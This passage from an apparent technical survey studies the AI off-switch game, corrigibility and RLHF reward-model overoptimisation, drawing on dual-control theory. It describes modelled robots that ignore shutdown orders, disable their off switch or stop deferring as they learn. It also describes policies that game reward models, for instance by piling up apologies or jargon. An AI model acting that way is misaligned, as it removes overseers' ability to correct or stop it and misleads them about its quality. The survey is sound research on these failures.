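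A designer who tries to secure deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to ask but reduces the value of its choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this by giving the robot a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences and varying how much it trusts the estimate. The robot's choices are most valuable when its uncertainty matches the true Bayesian posterior, and the loss from excess uncertainty is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

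In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot's uncertainty comes from learning rather than from a designer's assumption. Before the game, the human sends a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto, and the robot fits a statistical model to them. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. They also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone trying to minimise their own utility, and prefer to model a person who has trouble telling similar options apart.

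### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that errors in the human's answers undermine the case for deference more seriously than these thresholds suggest. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If the answer Rob hears misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, because she lies, deceives herself or is misheard, he does better by booking without asking. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident prior belief would lead Rob to act without asking.

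Rob still values information in this example. With an error rate of 2%, letting Alice decide is worth a little less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. The value-of-information theorem applies only to the second arrangement, where the listener keeps all the original options. If Rob defers, he can no longer book after Alice refuses. The two arrangements are worth the same in the original game only because a rational human's refusal always convinces the robot not to act.

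A designer could reply that a robot with a reasonable prior ought to disregard unreliable answers. Neth accepts this, but objects that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. The objection is strong for a robot that is confident for bad reasons, but matters less for the unsure robot above, which tolerates an error rate of more than a fifth in the answers.

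Neth also argues that an agent may not value information at all. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent can rationally refuse free information if it follows a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses a range of probabilities when evidence is limited. An agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly can also rationally refuse it. Real agents have reason to allow for this possibility because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

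Suppose a robot scores each option by its mean payoff minus one standard deviation, and expects a free answer from a perfectly rational human. For the unsure robot, the payoff from asking has a mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 1.49, so asking scores −0.09. Switching off scores 0, so the robot switches itself off, although asking could never have turned out worse than that. The confident robot asks, because asking scores 0.514 and acting scores 0.5. The rule penalises any spread in the payoff, including the chance of a better result than expected, so the robot asks when it is nearly sure and switches itself off when it most needs an answer. Exponential utility doesn't have this effect, because it is a form of expected utility. Whether a cautious agent asks or switches itself off can therefore depend on which formula its designer uses for caution.

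### When the robot knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human may do best not to ask. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot has deletion code that suits one of the versions, and only the robot knows which.

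| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where the two kinds of code have an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The payoff rises to 7/4 if the robot runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. Asking about the 1.0 code lowers the payoff because the human refuses when the code would work and approves when it wouldn't. The robot can therefore be quite unsure what its action is worth and still gain nothing by asking.

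The obvious remedy is to inform the human better, and it sometimes works. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always ask without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the best robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit does best with a robot that always asks, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human sees the full version number, the best expected payoff rises to 4/3, because the pair can avoid the one disastrous combination, which has a payoff of −5, and take the action in every other case. To do this, the robot has to act without asking on one of the two types of code.

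These results are for a single round in which the robot loses nothing by asking. They hold even if the human ignores what the robot's decision to ask reveals about its code. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### More rounds and other sources

With several decisions ahead, the robot has more reason to ask and also more reason to stay switched on. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a game of 100 rounds with two actions, a worth −1 and b worth 1. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for the assistance game.) The robot proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, the robot would comply. In the longer game, having learned that a is bad, it could propose b in the next round and perhaps earn 1 in each remaining round. Its best policy is therefore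 to ignore the instruction, do nothing this round and stay on.

Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human orders a shutdown when they could have said "wait", the robot can infer that it has nothing useful left to offer. The fix depends on the human using the two answers correctly, which gets harder as the proposed plans get longer. The human could approve each small step instead, but then the burden of asking adds up, as with their example of a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. The best robot asks about some actions and takes others without asking, as the cost rule above implies. Freedman and Gleave also observe that when their robots fail to shut down, the robots typically pause or wait for more information and are unlikely to carry out the action that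 the human refused.

A prober may also find a better source of information than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other sources of information about U, it might disable its off switch, consult one of them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the availability of other sources among the conditions on which deference depends, together with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. If another source is free and perfect, the robot does equally well consulting it or a rational human, but it prefers the other source if the human sometimes errs.

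### Obedience that fades

As the robot learns, it gains less from asking, and the gain falls steeply. With the mean held at 1, the gain is 0.396 at a standard deviation of 2, 0.083 at 1, 0.004 at 0.5 and about two millionths at 0.25. If asking carries any fixed penalty, a robot that keeps learning will stop asking well before it is certain.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the effect of learning over many rounds. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot treats each order as noisy evidence about them. In the simulations there are ten actions and ten features, and the human tends to order better actions but often errs. The robot starts out obedient. As it learns the weights, it obeys less, until it follows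 only the best orders. By then its actions are worth more to the human than those of a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that the two behave the same only if the human is perfectly rational.

This best possible robot is certainty-equivalent. It computes the average of the weights under its belief and takes the action that would be best if that average were the truth. This policy is optimal here because value is linear in the weights and the robot receives the orders whatever it does, so it has no reason to probe. Certainty equivalence was optimal for the same reason in a system with an unknown constant offset. Fading deference therefore does not show that a robot is probing. To recognise a prober, one would have to make the robot give up some value to get the human's guidance, and see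 whether it still sought guidance when it had most to learn.

Becoming less obedient over time is good for the human as long as the robot is learning the right thing. Milli and colleagues test what happens when the robot's model is wrong. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient than it should be but still ends up outperforming blind obedience. If the model leaves out features that the human cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than if it had followed orders. It grows confident in its estimate and treats orders that its model cannot explain as human errors.

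Milli and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard. A simple robot, which picks the weights that best explain the orders and ignores any prior belief, should follow almost every order if that order is the only evidence it has. So the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks how often this rule holds. If the rule often fails, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improves the result when features are missing and does no lasting harm when none are. The check relies on a known property of the simple estimator, and Milli and colleagues know of no comparable test for the optimal robot.

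In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes a related case against relying on uncertainty. In this model, the robot may lose its incentive to follow shutdown instructions if its programmed reward function differs from the human's. Critics of the uncertainty approach call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post gives the example of an AI convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes.

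The difficulty affects all three controllers because each acts on its belief. Some researchers therefore look for deference that does not depend on uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs can fail to be corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown. The result assumes, among other things, that shutdown earns no reward and that the agent's reward function gives positive reward to states humans consider catastrophic. Better probing would not help such an agent, because the fault lies in its reward function. Nayebi instead proposes separate utilities in strict order of priority. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply limited human oversight, without trying to infer what the human wants.

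*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the current task. A robot built this way would ask about ordinary actions as long as the answers were useful enough to justify asking, and would obey the stop command even after it had no questions left.

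## Language models trained on a learned reward model

Each robot in the off-switch game had a belief about what the human wanted. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually use something simpler, a reward model. This learned function gives each answer a single score that predicts how highly people would rate it. RLHF researchers call a method "greedy" if it optimises that score directly, "pessimistic" if it lowers uncertain scores and "optimistic" if it raises them. These terms correspond roughly to certainty-equivalent, cautious and actively probing control. This correspondence is an interpretation that the RLHF papers discussed below do not make.

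### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a reference model, which is a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They then fit a reward function r to many such choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

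exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

An answer that scores one point higher than the other should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The fitted reward model, r̂, is the function within some family of neural networks that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Finally, developers train the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy π, to maximise

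E[r̂(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy drifts away, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β)

With β = 0.5, for example, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 7.4. Nobody can add up this expression over all possible answers, so developers approach the best policy in small steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual loop: the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the KL penalty, and the PPO algorithm updates the policy while limiting the size of each change.

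Two shortcuts are common. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy so that developers can train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that DPO with exact optimisation gives the same policy as greedy RLHF. Kang also distinguishes offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online training, which repeatedly collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers and refits the reward model.

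### One score, used as if it were true

The objective above is certainty-equivalent because it uses r̂ in place of the true reward and does not depend on how accurate r̂ is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that a standard reward model outputs one number and no measure of uncertainty. If two reward models give identical scores, the best policy for a given β is the same, even if developers fitted one model to a thousand comparisons and the other to a million. The certainty-equivalent valve controller ignored its variance in the same way.

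The objective also assigns no value to information from later comparisons. Online training corrects the reward model as it goes, but repeating this cycle doesn't make RLHF a form of probing, because the valve controller also updated its estimate after every move without planning for those updates.

Much of the caution in RLHF comes from the developers rather than the objective. They choose β, stop training early and test the result on people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts because a high reward-model score is not enough.

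### Why the kind of estimate matters

Certainty equivalence need not do harm here. As in the off-switch game, the expected payoff is linear in the unknown reward, and the KL penalty doesn't depend on that reward. A developer with a correct belief and no chance to learn more would therefore do best to optimise the mean reward function under that belief.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include a short proof of a related fact. Let r̂ be the posterior mean, which is the average of the true reward given all the comparisons. Then for any policy that chooses answers using only the prompt and the comparisons,

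E[true reward] = E[r̂]

This holds however hard the policy optimises r̂. An individual answer's true reward can still fall below its score, but on average the score is not inflated, and a policy that raises the average score also raises the average true reward. The result requires a correct prior over rewards and a correct model of how people choose.

A fitted reward model gives the scores that best explain the comparisons, and these are generally not posterior means. Where comparisons are scarce, there may be little to shrink an extreme score towards the average. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each fitted score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with variance 1. An answer with a score of 3 is then worth only 1.5 on average. High scores tend to have positive errors, so optimising for them tends to select answers that the model overrates.

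In that example the true reward rises half as fast as the score. Optimisation is harmful when the errors are larger for unusual answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A spurious feature gives the rare third answer the highest score, but the score ranks the two common answers correctly, so the reward model looks informative on ordinary samples. The reference model's average acceptability is 0.743, while a policy that optimises the score without limit always gives the third answer and gets 0.4.

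Real reward models make errors of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The optimiser also affects which errors matter. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification "decision-dependent" because optimisation changes the answers and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

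### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

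best-of-n: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

with different fitted constants α and γ for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n the whole gain has disappeared at twice the distance of the peak, and for reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n formula passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it held up at 60,000.

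Larger proxies and more comparisons made the fall gentler, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Noise like that in the example with a score of 3 only slows the rise, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models: a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured how the highest achievable gold reward grows with the number of comparisons M. Their theory bounds the gain over the starting policy by roughly

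σ√(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A divergence of K is enough to pick the best of about e^K answers, while M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n), which gives the two limits.

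The measured peaks fit √(log M) very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The fit to log M is almost as good (0.990), but the fits to √M and M are far worse (0.803 and 0.571). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would help only slowly.

Both experiments used a model as the judge, so they don't measure any gap between what people choose and what they want. The same pattern appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-style training, which has no separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model was trained on a proxy reward for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from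 −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

Refitting the reward model during training helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds γd log k to the final gold reward, assuming the constants stay the same across rounds. But *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), citing 2025 work by Wolf and colleagues, reports that overoptimisation persists under this kind of repeated training.

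### What the KL penalty measures

The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, as caution would, but it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, raising the probability of either by the same amount carries the same penalty, even if people have judged hundreds of answers like the first and none like the second. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, but warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

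Distance from the reference model does say something about uncertainty, because the comparisons usually come from that model and people therefore seldom judge its rare answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence reflects this too weakly. A standard inequality shows why. If e is the reward model's error on an answer, then

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(E_π[π/π_ref] × E_ref[e²])

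The last factor is the mean squared error on the reference model's answers, which training on comparisons reduces. The factor before it limits how much optimisation can magnify that error. Suppose the policy raises one answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. That answer contributes 250 to the magnifying factor but only 3.1 to the KL divergence, because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself, and prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting method is robust to overoptimisation.

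Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are not extremely rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they note that future ones might not.

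A developer could make the KL penalty more cautious by adjusting it to the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows like log(pM), so that a policy is optimised less against a reward model fitted to fewer comparisons. This would account for overall uncertainty but still wouldn't distinguish a well-tested answer from an untested one.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

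To be cautious about particular answers, a developer needs an estimate of uncertainty for each of them. The usual method is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or training samples, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The developer can then optimise the lowest score in the group, or the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that both rules, along with the plain mean, are special cases or approximations of

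r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the expectation is over the belief about an answer's reward. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). It is the same exponential-utility rule that made a robot risk-averse in the off-switch game. A large β gives the mean and a very small β gives the worst case. Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, but observe that the two play different roles and need not match.

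*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty to best-of-n sampling, subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's score before choosing the highest. Such penalties are only as good as the uncertainty estimates. If every member of an ensemble has learned to give apologies high scores, the members agree, and an apologetic answer gets no penalty. Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. With five members, the relative error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

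*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of errors in the reward, when a reasoning model later adapts online. This can happen when the policy reaches answers unlike the reward model's training data. Developers tend to assume that staying close to the reference model in the offline phase makes the online phase safer.

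### A choice between two answers

Suppose a reward model estimates the reward of answer A as 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward of answer B as 1.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The table shows the results of different rules, calculated for this example. The last row gives the expected gain from learning an answer's true reward before choosing.

| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
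| Point estimate | 1.0 | 1.3 | Choose B |
| Estimate minus half a standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.8 | Choose A |
| Estimate minus half the variance | 0.98 | 0.8 | Choose A |
| Value of information | 0.006 | 0.267 | Ask about B |

The certainty-equivalent rule picks B and the cautious rules pick A. The active learner requests a label for B, because learning B's reward is worth about 45 times as much as learning A's. B may well turn out worse than A, but A would have to be far better than expected to overtake B's estimate.

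Without a label, the right choice depends on how B's score of 1.3 was obtained. If it is a true posterior mean, B is the better choice and the penalty lowers the average reward by 0.3. If the numbers are raw fitted scores and their standard deviations describe the noise, they first need to be shrunk toward the prior mean. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, A shrinks to 0.96 and B to 0.65, so A is better even for a risk-neutral developer. In practice, a penalty on uncertainty may help mainly because it compensates for omitting this shrinkage.

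Labels in RLHF are usually comparisons, which are noisier than direct measurements. By numerical integration, one Bradley-Terry comparison of A with B is worth about 0.079 for a single choice, less than a third of the value of learning B's reward exactly. A reward model scores answers to many prompts, so one label can be worth much more if it improves many similar choices.

The rules also differ in what the system learns if people label only the answers it chooses. Under the certainty-equivalent rule, the system chooses B, gets a label on it and corrects B's score if it was too high, so it learns by accident, as some controllers did in Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations. Under the cautious rule, it chooses A, learns nothing about B and chooses A again, which is the turn-off failure for B.

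### Exploring without trying to

Ordinary online RLHF relies on accidental learning of this kind. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes its exploration as passive, because it comes only from the randomness of the model's answers. In theory that can be enough. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an algorithm using the current estimate, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty, has regret that grows only like log T over T rounds. The KL penalty makes this possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy never changes an answer's probability under the reference model by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so it keeps sampling every answer that the reference model would give. This randomness has the same effect as the noise that Mania and colleagues added to certainty-equivalent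 control.

Kang proves an even stronger result for a more lenient measure of regret, which counts only the answer that the reward model ranks highest. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays bounded however long it runs.

These guarantees assume that the reward model can represent the true reward function, and Kang's also requires a clear gap between the best answer and the rest. Overoptimisation is worst when the reward model can't represent what people want, so the theorems leave out some of the most worrying cases. Wu and colleagues' bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

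Xie, Foster and colleagues (*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, 2024) construct a problem with two answers in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. They prove that online DPO can fail to find a near-optimal policy for as many as ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Online DPO can correct its estimate of an overrated answer because it keeps giving that answer, but it may hardly ever try an underrated one.

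### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Xie and colleagues address this by adding a bonus to online DPO. In each round their algorithm, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with one from a fixed model, normally the reference model. The bonus, an extra term in the objective, lowers the probability of the fixed model's sampled answers, which leaves more probability for answers that training has not yet covered. XPO's guarantee avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on another, Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the version without the bonus. However, Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change these scores by 3 or 4 points, so the experiment doesn't establish an advantage for XPO.

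The evidence for choosing comparisons by their uncertainty is stronger. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated human choices. For each prompt, their algorithm samples 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts the winner of every possible pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

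With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from training online, which beat the offline method even with randomly chosen pairs. Choosing informative pairs improved results further. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports smaller reductions for earlier methods. One reduced the number of labels by 33–68%, and another halved it by requesting human feedback only when the difference in reward between two answers was poorly estimated.

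The DeepMind system combines two of the controllers. It probes when it picks comparisons, but it trains the policy on the reward model's point estimate and doesn't use the ensemble's uncertainty. It probes explicitly, using ensemble disagreement as a proxy for the value of information. This could waste labels on disagreements that don't affect any choice, a fault the bonus controller also showed in Klenske and Hennig's tests. Sampling the candidates from the current policy limits the waste, because the model might give those answers.

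### The pipeline and the deployed model

A training pipeline that actively probes does not necessarily produce a model that asks questions. In the DeepMind experiment, people (or simulated raters) compare two finished answers, and the ensemble's uncertainty affects only which comparisons they see. The trained policy does not include the ensemble. Its randomness doesn't represent a belief about reward either, because β controls how widely it spreads its answers, whether or not the reward model is accurate. Such a model might give answer B with complete fluency whether or not the pipeline had carefully investigated similar answers.

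A pipeline that never probes can also produce a model that gathers information, if training optimises the score of whole conversations. Suppose half the people who send an ambiguous request want a summary and half want a translation. The reward model gives 1 for the right result and 0 for the wrong one, and deducts 0.1 if the user first has to answer a question. Responding at once scores 0.5 on average and asking first scores 0.9, so training will favour asking. If 95% of users want a summary, giving one at once scores 0.95 on average, and training will favour that instead. The trained model behaves like the probing robot in the off-switch game, although its reward model is a point estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

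This works because the model is uncertain about the user's situation, and the user's reply can resolve that uncertainty before the conversation ends. The reward model only has to score a good result highly when given the full exchange. In dual-control terms, the training objective is certainty-equivalent about what people value in general, but it accounts for what the model can later learn about what this user wants. If training instead scores each reply separately, a question gets no credit for the better answer it would lead to. Generating a long answer word by word involves many decisions, but it doesn't help because the model learns nothing new about the user along the way. Asghari and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work and suggest adding a model that predicts later rewards. Developers can also train models specifically to ask clarifying questions.

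Training on conversations doesn't make the policy account for errors in its reward model. If the reward model overrates apologies, the policy will learn to apologise over many turns instead of one, and will have no incentive to check whether people like it. Asking questions can also be overoptimised. If the reward model overrated questions because they seem considerate, the policy would learn to ask them when it already had enough information to answer.

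## Planners designed to be cautious about their reward

RLHF developers who want caution usually have to add it to a reward model that lacks it. Other researchers have designed agents that start with a belief about the reward and act cautiously on it. Inverse reward design produces a robot that avoids anything its designer never considered. The k-of-N criterion produces an agent that looks for an action with a dependable reward. A pessimistic agent with a mentor hands over control when the mentor seems likely to do better. Only the agent with a mentor asks for help, and only its caution decreases as it gains experience after training. The papers do not discuss dual control, so the comparisons with the valve controllers are this report's own, as are the worked numbers without a named source.

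### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a reward function in a few settings and stops adjusting it once the robot behaves well there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the finished function is therefore only evidence about what the designer wants, and that the robot should read it in the light of those settings. In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. A designer whose true weights are w writes down a given reward with probability proportional to

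exp(β w·f)

where f lists the average feature totals that a robot following the written reward would produce in the training setting, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights.

If the training setting contains no lava, the lava entry of f is zero whatever reward the designer writes, so the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about lava from the reward. A robot that took the reward literally would use whatever weight the function happened to give lava.

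As in the off-switch game, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward, so the posterior alone does not make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. For a normal belief, the worst of 20 draws lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule resembles the score used by the risk-averse robot in the off-switch game. The degree of caution depends on the number of draws, rising from 1.54 standard deviations with 10 draws to 2.51 with 100, whereas in the valve's cautious law it came from the squared error.

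The planner also needs a fallback. For the valve, the natural one was u = 0. In inverse reward design, the training behaviour determines only the relative rewards of outcomes, so the designer has to choose a reference point before comparing worst cases. One option is to set the value of the starting position to zero under every sampled reward, which makes a very uncertain robot try to stay where it is. Another is to set the value of typical training behaviour to zero, so that the robot tries to do what it would have done in training. The second option worked best in a preliminary comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

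### Lavaland

The method was tested in a grid world where the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass where possible and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and compared it with the share for a robot that optimised the written reward literally.

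There were four conditions. In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never had to think about it. In the reward-hacking condition, two sensors agreed throughout training, but on lava one read "grass" and the other "target". The other two conditions had no lava feature, and each terrain produced noisy readings of 50 numbers. In one, the designer fitted a reward directly to 1,000 sample readings of dirt, grass and target. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to name those three terrains and gave the names rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.

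Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the results as bar charts without exact figures. The cautious planner largely avoided lava in the first two conditions and did about as well with the raw readings. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier could label a lava cell as a target before planning began, and caution about the reward for targets does not help a robot that has already made that mistake.

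The planner was also much more reliable when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. Taking it at each step only requires that some sampled reward give a low value to the terrain at that step, whereas a single worst case for the path requires one sample that gives low values to every dangerous terrain.

### When the unfamiliar thing is harmless

The same rule steers the robot away from good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Suppose the robot's belief about the reward of some unfamiliar ground has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it plans with 20 draws from that belief. It will accept any detour around it that lowers its reward by less than about 1.87. So it would give up 0.5 in reward on every trip to avoid ground that is harmless.

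A planner can avoid lava without being risk-averse if its prior allows for disasters. If there is a 5% chance that unfamiliar ground will destroy a robot worth 100, and the ground is otherwise harmless, crossing it has an expected value of −5, so even a risk-neutral planner will go round. The worst-case rule partly makes up for a prior that omits such disasters, but it penalises unfamiliar gold just as heavily.

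The robot's detours resemble turn-off in that it never crosses the ground and its belief never changes. They differ in that the robot loses no evidence about the reward by avoiding the ground, whereas the controller could have resolved its uncertainty with one large turn of the valve. The robot does not observe the true reward and gets all its evidence about it from the designer, so crossing would show the robot what the ground does to it but not whether the designer minds.

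A robot in this position can learn only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will matter most for using the posterior well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extend the method with active learning.

Designers can also provide more evidence. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, had 30 people design rewards for five grid maps, once as a single reward for all five and once as a separate reward for each map. Software merged the separate rewards into one posterior. The separate rewards took less time to write and led to better behaviour on 100 new maps, and participants rated designing them 5.49 for ease of use, against 2.35 for the single reward. A 60-person study with a robot arm had the same outcome. The robot in these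 studies planned with the posterior mean, so it was certainty-equivalent, and the improvement came from better evidence rather than caution.

### The worst k of N rewards

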